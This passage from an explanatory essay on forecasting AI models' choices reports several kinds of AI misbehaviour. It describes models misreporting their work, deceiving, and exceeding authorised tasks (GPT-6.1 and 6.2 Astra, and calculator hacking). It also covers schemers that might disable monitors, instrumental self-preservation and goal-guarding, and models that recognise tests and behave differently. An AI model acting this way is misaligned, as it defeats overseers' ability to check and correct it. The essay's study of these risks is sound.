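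The size of the correlation can depend on which answers researchers allow, even when the questions are similar. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) compared how 24 models ranked sixteen values, such as privacy and truthfulness, with the values they favoured in 3,000 moral dilemmas. The researchers call the second set of preferences revealed, but the models' answers to the dilemmas had no consequences, so they are also stated preferences under the definition used here.

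When the models had to pick a side in both parts, agreement between the two rankings varied widely across models. Mahajan and colleagues then let the models answer "equal" or "depends" when comparing values in the abstract, and ignored those answers when computing the rankings. Agreement rose in many models. For the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. When a model has to choose between two values it ranks equally, its answer may reflect the order of the options or incidental wording. Dropping these cases left mostly the strong preferences.

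Allowing the same neutral answers in the dilemmas had the opposite effect, and for many models the correlation fell to about zero or below. This does not mean that the models acted against their values, because neutral answers leave fewer decisions to analyse. If a model answers "depends" in 98 per cent of 3,000 dilemmas, only 60 decisions remain for ranking sixteen values, and the ranking will be mostly noise. The same models can therefore look principled or inconsistent depending on how the researchers handle neutral answers.

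Numerical answers can also be inconsistent across different kinds of question. Suppose a model estimates that a traveller would pay at most $400 for one hotel room and $460 for another, and both cost $300. It should also estimate that the second room's price could rise by $60 before the traveller had no preference between them. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked six models both kinds of question about flights, apartments and hotels, and found large, persistent disagreements between the answers. The models were judging the preferences of a user described in the prompt, not their own. But if two ways of asking about the same rooms give different utilities, researchers should be careful about using one to predict the other.

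### Beliefs, mistakes and preferences

A new setting can also change a model's beliefs or planning ability, and a researcher may mistake either change for a change in preference. A doctor who sends a sick patient home may care too little about missing an illness, or may have thought the patient was well.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, separated the two by asking models for the probability *p* that a patient had a certain condition and, in a separate conversation, for a decision. The model could diagnose the condition, rule it out, or defer. If $c_{FP}$ is the cost of a false alarm, $c_{FN}$ the cost of a missed illness and $c_D$ the cost of deferring, then the expected costs are

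$$\text{diagnose: }(1-p)\,c_{FP}\qquad \text{rule out: }p\,c_{FN}\qquad \text{defer: }c_D$$

Suppose a model assigns a penalty of 1 to a false alarm, 4 to a missed illness and 0.4 to deferring. For a patient whose probability of illness is 0.3, the expected penalty is 0.7 for diagnosing, 1.2 for ruling out illness and 0.4 for deferring, so the model should defer. If the penalty for deferring were 0.8, it should diagnose. Yamin and colleagues estimated the penalties that best explained many such decisions, using softmax to allow for erratic choices. They also asked each model what penalties it would use. The table shows how often a model's decision was the best one given its penalties and the relevant probability.

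| Model | Costs the model reported | Costs inferred from its decisions | Inferred, with the model's own probability in the prompt | Inferred, with the true probability in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% | 89.8% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% | 99.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% | 90.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% | 98.8% |

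The models described their own priorities inaccurately, exaggerating how much worse a missed illness was than a false alarm. However, the comparison favours the inferred costs, because the researchers fitted them to the same decisions they used for scoring. High consistency can also come from a very simple policy. In some conditions the models deferred almost every time, which a low enough cost of deferring would explain.

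When a prompt told a model which costs to use, the costs inferred from its later decisions usually moved towards those in the prompt, but they often fell short or overshot. For GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, they moved the wrong way in a quarter of cases. Mahajan and colleagues had even less success when they put a model's own ranking of the sixteen values into its instructions. A few models then followed the ranking more closely in the dilemmas, but many followed it less closely.

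Games add the problem of planning, since a player may be generous now only because she expects a return later. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, allowed for this when they estimated the preferences of three models. They assumed that a model values an outcome by

$$U=\tfrac{1}{10}\left\{\theta_m\left[(1-\theta_a)X+\theta_aY\right]-\theta_{eq}|X-Y|+\theta_{env}E\right\}$$

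*X* is the model's earnings, *Y* its partner's and *E* the effect on the environment. The weights $\theta_m$, $\theta_{eq}$ and $\theta_{env}$ measure concern for money, equality and the environment, and $\theta_a$ is altruism, the share of the concern for money that goes to the partner. The researchers also estimated how closely the model follows its utilities, how much it discounts the future, how often it looks only one round ahead, how much it tends to repeat its last move, and how often it picks at random.

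In one of the games, each player has ten tokens and can put any number of them into a common fund. Suppose each token a player contributes returns 0.5 to her and gives 0.8 to her partner, so she loses 0.5 on each token. If her altruism is one half, and we ignore equality and the environment, the part in square brackets changes by 0.5 × (−0.5) + 0.5 × 0.8 = +0.15 for each token, and she should contribute all ten. If her altruism is zero, it changes by −0.5 for each token, and she should contribute nothing.

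Abels and colleagues estimated altruism from fifteen tests, ten established and five designed for the study, with tasks such as dividing money between oneself and another person. Altruism was near one half for all three models in the tests but close to zero in all three games. Concern for the environment was also lower in the games. The researchers then used the test results to predict choices in the last round of each game, and all three models earned more for themselves than predicted. Poor planning cannot explain this, because in the last round there is no future left to plan for. Preferences fitted in one game still helped to predict choices in the others, so the models were not erratic.

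### Unstable preferences or other motives?

One explanation for these failures is that the preferences are not stable. A model that weighs its partner's earnings as much as its own in a test but ignores them in a game would then have different preferences in the two settings. The other explanation is that the model keeps its original preference, but the new setting adds motives that outweigh it.

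Edwards could take the second view and distinguish two acts that look like one, as he did with Locke's reluctant pleader. Choosing which outcome is better and choosing the next word of an essay have different motives. A model could rank 60 giraffes above one jellyfish without having a stronger motive to write a good sentence for the giraffes.

A fitted utility gap is also weaker evidence of a motive's strength than it seems. It measures how reliably a model picks one option over another when little else is at stake. Even a perfectly stable preference can be too weak to affect behaviour once another motive is involved. Most people would take £2 over £1 every time, for example, but few would write a better essay for the extra pound.

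Slama and colleagues suggest that the other motive may be helpfulness. Companies train models heavily to be helpful, which may lead the models to do a task well whoever benefits. But if the models in the writing experiment had already been doing their best, the plea for effort should not have improved their work so much. A defender of the explanation could answer that training makes models follow the prompt, and that the plea was a request for more effort. That may be right, but it redefines the motive to fit the result. If the revised explanation is correct, preferences should affect a model's work more when it has had less training in helpfulness. Slama and colleagues propose testing this.

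They also consider that the rankings may reflect associations picked up in training, with no goal behind them. If so, a model's preference is a real disposition but mostly affects how it answers comparison questions. This fits the overall pattern well, since the rankings predicted advice, which is close to a comparison question, but had little effect on the quality of work.

The medical decisions are harder to explain by an added motive. When Yamin and colleagues put a model's own probability estimate into the prompt, the model deferred less, and its choices implied that deferring had become worse relative to a false alarm. The estimate came from the same model and the same evidence, so it gave no new reason to think that deferring was worse. It is simpler to conclude that the trade-off itself was not stable than that seeing a number made the model treat the case as more settled.

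The results from the games are less clear. All three models put their own earnings first in all three games, which could reflect either a separate motive to play well or a preference that depends on the setting. Both explanations lead to the same predictions for further games. To separate them, researchers could present a standard test as a one-round game with the same payoffs and see whether altruism disappears.

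### Measuring the other motives first

We can reconcile any result with a stable preference by appealing to other motives. In the earlier example, sorting led writing metaphors by 2.2 in utility, so the model chose it 90 per cent of the time. Now suppose that a user says she is in a hurry, and the model picks sorting over metaphors only half the time. We can say that her hurry gave the model a motive of strength 2.2 against sorting. If it had picked sorting 10 per cent of the time, we would have said 4.4. When we choose the strength after seeing the result, the claim that the preference is stable fits anything the model does. It becomes as empty as "the strongest motive wins" when "strongest" is defined as whichever motive won, and nobody could have used it to predict what the model would do for this user.

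The claim becomes testable again if we measure the motive first. Suppose the model working for the hurried user chooses sorting over translating 50 per cent of the time, down from 75. The motive against sorting then has a strength of 1.1. If it affects only sorting and adds to the other utilities, the model should now choose sorting over metaphors 75 per cent of the time, and translating over metaphors 75 per cent of the time, as before. Either prediction could be wrong. If both were right, we would have good reason to think that the old preferences remained and one new motive had been added.

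The added motives must also be few. If the user's hurry can change the appeal of every task by a different amount, we have to measure every task again, and the old utilities no longer help us predict anything.

Yamin and colleagues used each model's original costs to forecast how much its decisions would improve once the prompt supplied the true probabilities. Predicted and actual improvement were negatively correlated (−0.26). The correlation rose to 0.75 when the researchers used new costs, inferred from the decisions the models made after seeing the probabilities. These new costs help to explain what the prompt changed, which was the researchers' purpose, but nobody could have known them before the models made those decisions. When the prompt supplied a cost function instead, the correlation was 0.56 with the costs known in advance and 0.91 with costs inferred afterwards.

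Some effects of a setting seem regular enough to measure in advance. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026), every model picked the premium version of a product more often when the prompt associated the purchase with pleasure than when it associated it with practical use. The average model did so more than twice as often. Calling the purchase a special treat instead of a normal one raised the rate by 248 per cent, while paying with a gift card instead of from a bank account raised it by 36 per cent. A forecaster could estimate a cue's effect on some products and apply it to others, but would have to measure each cue separately.

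A forecaster who relied on a model's own account of its motives would often start with the wrong one, although asking the model would be much easier than inferring its motives from its choices. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had models choose between two drugs, policies or pieces of software, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes such as safety and efficacy. A formula that gave each attribute a weight predicted 80.4 per cent of held-out choices. When the models said which attribute had mattered most, the attribute they named matched the formula only 61 per cent of the time. Some of the disagreement may come from errors in the formula, which also got a fifth of the choices wrong. The models were not answering at random, because they almost never named an irrelevant attribute such as the symmetry of the packaging.

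## Can a designer foresee what its system will choose?

Language models often describe their own motives wrongly, so the companies that build them need other ways to predict what they will do. Unlike an outsider, a company knows what it was trying to build and how it trained the model, and it can run the model as often as it likes before anyone else uses it.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) considered the harder case of a system that does not exist yet and will be far more intelligent than any human. He argued that nearly any level of intelligence could be combined with nearly any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. A highly intelligent machine's only final goal might be to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. If he was right, we can't infer a system's goals from its intelligence. But Bostrom thought we could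 still predict its behaviour in at least three ways.

### Design, inheritance and useful means

The most direct way to predict what a system will choose is to find out what its designers intend. If they can make it steadily pursue their chosen goal, we can predict that it will do so and that a more intelligent system will find better ways to achieve that goal. We could make this forecast before the system existed if we knew who would build it and what they wanted. The forecast assumes that the designers know how to give the system a goal, that this goal matches what they meant, and that it doesn't change later. Bostrom described only what would follow if designers had this skill, and did not claim that it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligent system a goal that respects human beings.

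A system might also inherit its motives. Bostrom's example was a detailed digital copy of a human brain, which might still want what that person wanted even after engineers made it more intelligent. He warned that either the copying or the later improvements could corrupt those motives. Language models inherit motives more loosely, from the writing of many people who wanted very different things, so we can't tell which motives a model took from the text just by knowing where the text came from.

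Finally, some means are useful for almost any goal. An agent with a goal for the future can usually do more to achieve it by continuing to exist, so it has a reason to keep itself running even if it doesn't value its own survival. It also has a reason to stop people from changing its goals, because with new goals it would no longer work towards the old ones. Bostrom compares this to filing a tax return. Hardly anyone wants to file one for its own sake, but failing to file interferes with most other things people want. We can therefore predict that a stranger will probably file a return even if we don't know what he cares about.

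This kind of forecast assumes that the agent has goals about the future and is intelligent enough to see what would serve them. Even then, the forecast can be wrong, because an agent might deliberately change its own goals, for example so that others could trust it to keep a bargain. A reason to stay in existence is also only one motive among many, so to predict a particular choice we would need to know whether that motive was the strongest.

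### What training selects

A programmer who writes a chess program by hand can set out its goals in a few lines, such as by making a queen worth nine pawns. If the program gives up its queen for a rook, she can look up the values it compared. A language model's preferences come from training instead. The company rewards some answers and then has to find out by experiment what dispositions the model has acquired. Even Buchanan and Foster, who trained a model to have a chosen attitude to risk, had to test it to learn whether they had succeeded.

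In 2025 Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed the behavioral selection model for predicting which motives training will produce. It treats training as selection among cognitive patterns, the pieces of a network's processing that drive its choices. A pattern gains influence over the finished system if it leads to actions that training rewards, and loses it if it leads to actions that training discourages. To predict the system's motives, we ask which patterns would cause the actions most likely to get those patterns selected.

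Very different motives can do equally well in training. Suppose a company trains a system to write programs and rewards it when its programs pass certain tests. The system can cheat by writing the expected answers into the program. A follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, describes three kinds of motive that would each lead it to cheat. A "fitness-seeker" wants the reward, or the influence that comes with it, for its own sake. A "schemer" has some other long-term goal and collects reward so that it will still have influence after release, when it can do more for that goal. A "kludge" is a bundle of narrower habits that happened to earn reward, such as writing in the expected answers and flattering users.

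The company could record everything the system did in training and still not know whether it had built a fitness-seeker, a schemer or a kludge. After release, the three would behave differently. A schemer might disable the software that monitors it, and a fitness-seeker might find ways of getting reward that nobody had thought to block. A kludge would probably keep using the tricks it learned in training, and is unlikely to be good at carrying out a plan unlike anything it met there. These systems behave alike only in training, whereas Armstrong and Mindermann's rival explanations of an agent imply the same behavior in every situation. A forecaster therefore has to find out which kind of system the company has made.

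The follow-up compares this with human evolution. Curiosity, a desire for status and a wish for children all helped some of our ancestors to leave descendants. Today curiosity may lead someone to become a researcher, and a desire for status may lead someone to collect followers on social media. But culture also shapes many human motives, so evolution does not explain them all. According to the follow-up, something similar may happen to AI systems as they gain memory and communicate with one another. The behavioral selection model also leaves out what happens when a system reflects on its own motives, which might matter more than anything else. The model is therefore more useful for listing the motives a designer should test for than for determining which ones a particular system has.

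### A release that OpenAI cancelled

In 2026 OpenAI found through testing that GPT-6.1 Astra, which it planned to release in October, did not behave as intended. The previous version, GPT-6 Astra, had done well on a test that gave models a difficult or impossible task and checked whether they went beyond the target they had permission to work on. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the older GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time when it ran without the safeguards of the public product, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Anyone predicting GPT-6.1 Astra's behaviour from its predecessor's would have expected it to stay within its limits too.

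Internal tests showed that GPT-6.1 Astra often didn't stay within its limits, and OpenAI cancelled the release at the end of September. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and tended to exceed its authorised task without checking back. It had also become less likely to stop before finishing a job. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described the difficulty of keeping a model within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles.

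One possible explanation is that training had strengthened the motive to finish the job until it outweighed the motive to ask permission, but OpenAI had not yet found the cause when it cancelled the release. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* adds that the company would investigate, keep the same base model for later versions, and train them with rewards for the right behaviour. OpenAI did foresee how the model might behave with the public in time to cancel the release, but it had to run the finished model to do so, because knowing what it had trained the model to do was not enough.

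OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, nearly two months after it dropped the earlier version, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's assessment that the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its makers intend) but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of reports on its work. OpenAI had cancelled the earlier version, GPT-6.1, partly because of how it reported its work, so a broadly similar problem remained in a model that OpenAI did release.

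OpenAI now takes precautions against choices it has not foreseen. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it says it trains its most advanced models without live internet access because it cannot yet fully rely on their alignment to prevent harm.

### Predicting the win but not the moves

A designer can sometimes foresee the result of a system's choices without foreseeing the choices themselves. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, made this point in 2008 using the chess champion Garry Kasparov. When Kasparov plays an amateur, we confidently expect him to win, but we can't predict his moves, because predicting them would require playing as well as he does.

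The result of a chess game can be far easier to predict than the moves. Suppose Kasparov is almost certain to win, but an observer has only a 50% chance of guessing each of his moves. In a game where he makes 40 moves, she would guess them all correctly about once in a trillion games.

When Kasparov plays an amateur, the result is easier to predict than the moves because a strong player adjusts to whatever happens. If the amateur blocks one attack, Kasparov finds another, so many different games end in the same way. To predict the result, we have to know what counts as winning, and that Kasparov is both trying to win and good at it. The rules of chess define winning, but the designer of a trained system may not know its goal.

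Even when we know a system's goal, we may care about how it gets there as well as the result. Someone who knew that GPT-6.1 Astra had become better at finishing its work could have predicted that it would complete more tasks, but not that it might use outside tools when doing so was unsafe. A more capable system has more ways to reach its goal, so its methods are harder to foresee even though its success is easier to predict.

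### Predicting with a copy

A designer can predict a program's choice by running a copy of it, without understanding its motives. If the program is deterministic, a copy that starts in the same complete state and receives the same input will make the same choice. For the same reason, replaying a program from a saved state can test whether it is deterministic. But this kind of prediction requires the input, and a company wants to know what its model will do with requests that future users haven't written yet.

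In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues used old conversations to forecast how often a new model would misbehave. They took real conversations between ChatGPT users and an earlier model, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. A grading model then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the researchers used the resulting rates as their forecasts. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in OpenAI's GPT-5 series. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their forecasts before looking at how often the released model had misbehaved.

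They compared this method with tests built from prompts that had caused misbehaviour in the past. In 13 cases where the rate of a misbehaviour had changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the simulation predicted the direction of the change 12 times and the older tests 7 times. Predicting the rates themselves was harder. For GPT-5.4, the simulation did no better overall than assuming that each rate would be the same as for the previous model, partly because many of the rates had barely changed. Among the eleven that had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was closer than that assumption in eight.

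The largest error concerned a behaviour that the researchers call calculator hacking. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* describes how GPT-5.1 used its web browser as a calculator and then told users it had run a search. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.4 would do this 1.7 times per 100,000 replies. The released model did it 35.2 times per 100,000, about 21 times the predicted rate.

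To find out where such errors came from, Williams and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own release. The errors that remained could not be due to old conversations, so they had to come from differences between the simulation and the real service, such as tools that responded differently. These differences caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulation of the service, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5.

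A copy can also mislead its designer if it recognises a test and behaves differently as a result. Suppose a model exceeds its permissions in 1 per cent of real jobs but never in a test it recognises, and it recognises 99 per cent of tests. In 10,000 tests it will exceed its permissions about once, so the company will forecast a rate of 0.01 per cent, a hundred times too low. The Decoder reports that one real model, when asked whether it was in a test, correctly identified standard safety tests 98.9 to 100 per cent of the time. Conversations with real users give fewer clues, and Williams and colleagues found that models showed signs of suspecting a test about as often in their simulation as in real use.

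A model that recognises tests may behave worse in them than in real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes models that often reason about what a test is looking for, and that respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. A designer therefore can't correct a forecast based on tests by assuming that real behaviour is always worse. The models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests were useful for comparing models even though they underestimated how often the models respected warnings.

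More capable models may make this problem harder. OpenAI found that unrealistic responses from simulated tools can reveal that a task is a test, even when the task comes from a real user, and that more capable models are better at spotting these responses. According to the assessment Mowshowitz quotes, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra.

### Telling the agent what it will do

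In all these cases the designer can keep the forecast from the system. In 1965 the philosopher Michael Scriven argued that even with perfect knowledge, in a deterministic world, nobody could predict the choice of a person who wants above all to prove every prediction wrong. If the predictor announces A, the person picks B. Keeping the prediction secret doesn't help, because a person with enough knowledge and computing power could repeat the predictor's calculation, learn the answer and do the opposite. If the predictor reverses its answer to allow for this, the person could work out the reversed answer and defy that instead.

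In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), David Lewis and Jane Shelby Richardson replied that Scriven's argument tacitly assumes the predictor and the person can both finish their calculations. The predictor has to work out what the person will do, including the person's own calculations, and the person has to repeat the predictor's calculations.

Suppose each needs to do ten more steps than the other is able to do. If the predictor can do 1,000 steps and the person can do 500, the predictor needs 510 and finishes. The person needs 1,010, fails to learn the prediction, and so cannot deliberately defy it. If we swap their abilities, the person has enough steps but the predictor never reaches a prediction. Writing *m* for the number of steps the predictor can do and *n* for the number the person can do, both finish only if

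$$m\ge n+10\quad\text{and}\quad n\ge m+10$$

Together these would require *m* to be at least *m* + 20, which is impossible. Lewis and Richardson saw no reason to believe that any predictor and person could both finish, whatever the numbers. If both did, a flawless calculation from complete information would give a false answer.

They accepted a weaker conclusion, that for any predictor there could be a person who defeats it. It doesn't follow that one person could defeat every predictor, just as every number has a larger one but no number is larger than all the others. Imagining a person who can calculate for as long as it takes doesn't help, because we can imagine a predictor who does the same, and neither would ever finish because each would be waiting for the other.

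No predictor can work out correctly, for every computer program, whether it will pick A or B. If one existed, we could write a program that runs the predictor on that program's own text and picks the other option. The predictor would either be wrong about this program or never finish. Alan Turing used similar reasoning in 1936 to prove that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. A designer may still be able to predict the program she wrote, because the argument only rules out a method that works for all programs.

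### Why this does not refute determinism

The simplest contrary agent follows two instructions: pick B if the announcement is A, and pick A if the announcement is B. It is fully deterministic, because its instructions and the announcement together allow exactly one choice. No announcement can be correct, because each one causes the agent to pick the other option. But a predictor who has decided to announce A can know for certain that the agent will pick B, and could record that prediction in a sealed envelope.

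Ismael, in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, asked what would happen if Laplace's all-knowing intelligence had to reveal its forecast to a device built to do the opposite of whatever was forecast. Nothing in physics prevents anyone from building the device, but no intelligence could always tell it correctly what it was about to do. An intelligence outside a deterministic world, whose forecasts had no effect on that world, could still foresee every event in it. An intelligence inside the world has a harder task, because its announcements help cause the events it is trying to predict.

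A person can hear a forecast of their own choice and still fulfil it. In one of the prophecies that Edwards cited, Peter was told he would deny Jesus, insisted he would not, and then did. The contrary agent succeeds because defying the forecast is its strongest motive and it can act on that motive. If we knew this about a person, we could predict the defiance.

Philosophers draw different conclusions from the paradox. Ismael (2016), in *The Paradox of Predictability*, treats the ability to act against any forecast one hears as a kind of freedom compatible with deterministic laws. *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability* (2024) denies that the paradox has any consequences for determinism or the predictability of deterministic systems. Takács takes the paradox to show that scientific determinism is self-contradictory. The two-instruction agent is a good reason to reject Takács's view,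 because it is deterministic and falsifies every prediction announced to it, yet involves no contradiction.

### Announcements that come true

An agent may react to a forecast without making it false. In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed that this is possible for public forecasts of social events such as price changes. A forecast of expensive wheat, for example, may lead farmers to plant more, which lowers the price, but some lower forecast may lead them to plant exactly enough to make it correct.

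The same can happen with a single agent. Suppose each of two agents hears a forecast that it will pick A with probability *p*. One, the contrary agent, picks A if *p* is below one half and B otherwise. The other also leans against the forecast, but more gently, picking A with probability 0.9 − 0.8*p*.

| Announced probability of A | Contrary agent's actual probability | Gentler agent's actual probability |
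|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 |

No announcement is correct for the contrary agent. For the gentler one, a correct announcement has to satisfy

$$p=0.9-0.8p$$

so 1.8*p* = 0.9 and *p* = 0.5. The difference between the agents is that the gentler one's response changes smoothly. Its actual probability starts above the announced one, at 0.9 against 0, and ends below it, at 0.1 against 1, so the two have to be equal somewhere in between. The contrary agent's response jumps from 1 to 0 at one half and skips the point where they would have met.

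A forecaster could find the correct announcement without knowing the formula by repeatedly announcing the rate she last observed. If she first announces 0.9, the agent picks A 18 per cent of the time. If she then announces 0.18, the rate becomes 75.6 per cent. The distance between her announcement and 0.5 shrinks by a fifth each time, so her announcements will converge on 0.5 if the agent keeps reacting in the same way.

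The correct announcement isn't much use here, because someone who knows the probability is 0.5 can only guess which option the agent will pick. If the agent reacted less strongly, picking A with probability 0.9 − 0.1*p*, the correct announcement would be about 0.82, and a person who bet on A would usually win. A company can often avoid the problem by keeping its forecast out of the prompt, although later models may learn from forecasts it publishes.

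### A determined program with open options

Even an agent whose choice is fixed may have to work out what to do. In *Simple Deterministic Free Will*, the computer scientist John McCarthy (2002) described a program that lists its possible actions, works out the consequences of each, and takes the action whose consequences it prefers. Given two actions $a_1$ and $a_2$ in a situation *s*, the program chooses $a_1$ if it prefers Result($a_1$, *s*), the situation that would follow from $a_1$, to Result($a_2$, *s*). Otherwise it chooses $a_2$.

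In McCarthy's example, John can choose between an action that would leave him with $2 million and one that would leave him with $1 million, and he always prefers to be richer. The description of the two results doesn't determine what he will do, so McCarthy calls it a non-deterministic theory. Adding John's preference and the rule for choosing leaves only the first action. A program making this choice still has to consider both futures to compare them, even though the comparison can have only one outcome.

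The program compares results that are rough sketches of the future rather than complete states of the world. Both options are open given only these sketches, just as a language model could write either A or B if our description leaves out the state of its random number generator. McCarthy thought our own feeling of free will arises in a similar way, because we can observe the stage at which we have identified our options. He would say that Schopenhauer's man exercises free will when he compares his plans for the evening, even if he can reach only one decision.

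John's strongest preference determines his choice, as Edwards said it must, so whoever wrote that preference into the program can foresee what he will do. A company that trains a language model cannot foresee its choices this way, because no line of code states the model's preferences. McCarthy deliberately left a fuller theory of preferences out of his paper.

McCarthy's kind of free will depends on how a program works inside, so the program's behaviour alone may not reveal whether it has any. One noughts-and-crosses program might consider its possible moves, while another looks up each position in a table of correct replies. Both could make exactly the same moves, but only the first has free will in McCarthy's sense.

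McCarthy suggested an experiment to find out whether apes compare consequences. An ape pushes a lever left or right, which sends a prize past six baffles that deflect it towards the ape or a rival. The baffles can be set in 64 ways, and the ape can see how they are set. If it practises on 32 settings and then succeeds on the other 32 without further trial and error, he thought we could reasonably conclude that it was working out where the prize would go. This would rule out memorisation of the practice settings, but an ape that had found a simple rule covering all 64 settings could also pass without considering any consequences.

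## Are language models deterministic?

Running a copy of a program to predict its choice works only if the program is deterministic. A language model's choices can depend on other people's requests, because a server usually processes them together with the model's text. If the model is part of an agent, a program that lets it use tools and act on the results, its choices also depend on databases and websites. Hydari and Iqbal sort the causes of variation by where they enter: the sampling of tokens, the arithmetic and the servers that do it, the text the model receives, and the tools and environment around it.

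### Sampling

Hydari and Iqbal also write their two descriptions of a sampled token as formulas. If *P* stands for the model's probabilities, *D* for the decoder, *R* for the state of the pseudo-random generator and *Y* for the output, then

$$Y\sim D(P)\qquad\text{and}\qquad Y=D(P,R)$$

The first formula describes a draw from a distribution, and the second describes a function of fixed inputs.

Both are correct because the first summarises the second. In the sorting example at temperature 1, 73.1 per cent of the numbers the generator could produce lead to A. The first formula gives this share but leaves out which number came up. So "the model could have written B" is true only in the sense that another draw would have led to B, since this draw could not have.

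Hydari and Iqbal provide a short program that demonstrates this. It loads two copies of GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019, gives both the same seed, and samples 40 tokens from each on an ordinary processor. The copies start with the same text, so they compute the same probabilities, and because they also get the same random number, they pick the same token. Their texts then match at the next step, and the process repeats for all 40 tokens.

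If nobody sets a seed, the program usually gets one from the operating system, which may derive it from physical events such as the exact timing of hardware signals. Testing the model cannot show whether those events were themselves determined, which is a question for physics.

### Why temperature zero does not guarantee the same answer

At temperature zero, the decoder picks the highest-scoring token instead of sampling at random, so identical logits would produce identical answers. On most servers, however, the logits for the same prompt vary slightly between runs.

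The variation starts with the way computers add. They store most numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which Horace He wrote for the AI company in September 2025, gives an extreme example:

$$(0.1+10^{20})-10^{20}=0\qquad\text{but}\qquad 0.1+(10^{20}-10^{20})=0.1$$

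In the first sum, the computer can't store enough digits to keep the 0.1 beside such a large number, so it rounds the 0.1 away. In the second, the large numbers cancel before the computer adds the 0.1.

Rounding alone would not make the answers vary, because a computer that always added in the same order would always round in the same way. The graphics processors (GPUs) that run most language models divide their work among many cores, but the calculations that normally produce the logits do not depend on which core finishes first. Thinking Machines Lab therefore rejects the common explanation that the answers vary because GPUs add the cores' results in whatever order they finish. When the company multiplied the same two matrices a thousand times on a GPU, every result was identical to the last binary digit.

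The order of addition depends on how many requests the server is processing. Servers handle requests in batches to save time, and the software divides up the arithmetic differently for batches of different sizes. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang et al., 2026) illustrates this with a chip that has two processors and has to add four numbers for each request. With one request, each processor adds two of the numbers, and the chip combines the two results. With four requests, each processor takes whole requests and adds each one's numbers from left to right.

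Suppose the numbers are 1,000, 4, 4 and 4, and the chip keeps three significant digits, so it rounds any total above 1,000 to the nearest ten.

| Requests in the batch | Order of addition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One | (1,000 + 4) + (4 + 4) = 1,000 + 8 | 1,010 |
| Four | ((1,000 + 4) + 4) + 4 | 1,000 |

The exact total is 1,012. The chip gets a different wrong answer in each case, and it would get the same two wrong answers every time.

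A user who sends the same prompt twice may therefore get two different answers because the server was busier the second time. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, ask whether "same input" should cover the whole state of the system, including the rest of the batch. If determinism concerns the complete state, then it should, and the server can be deterministic even though its answers to the same prompt vary. The user doesn't know what other people are asking, which limits what she can predict but doesn't show that anything was undetermined.

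Batching also affects Edwards's claim that the strongest motive decides. If logits are the strengths of a model's motives, the model always follows the strongest one at temperature zero, but batch size can change which one is strongest. Batch size is not part of the model's input, so Edwards could not call it a motive. He could still accept it as a cause that alters the motives, much as he thought a person's current state alters how agreeable an option seems.

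### How much the answers vary

Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B, a large model from Alibaba, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It gave 80 different answers, each 1,000 tokens long. The most common one appeared only 78 times, so two answers picked at random would match less than 8 per cent of the time.

All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, through the statement that Feynman was born on 11 May 1918. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Queens is part of New York City, so both are true. But the model generated the rest of each answer from the words already in it, and later splits produced the other versions.

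Small differences can affect whether an answer is right as well as how it is worded. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four models at temperature zero under twelve conditions, combining two GPU types, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. Across these conditions, the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. The length of its answer to a given problem had a standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens on average.

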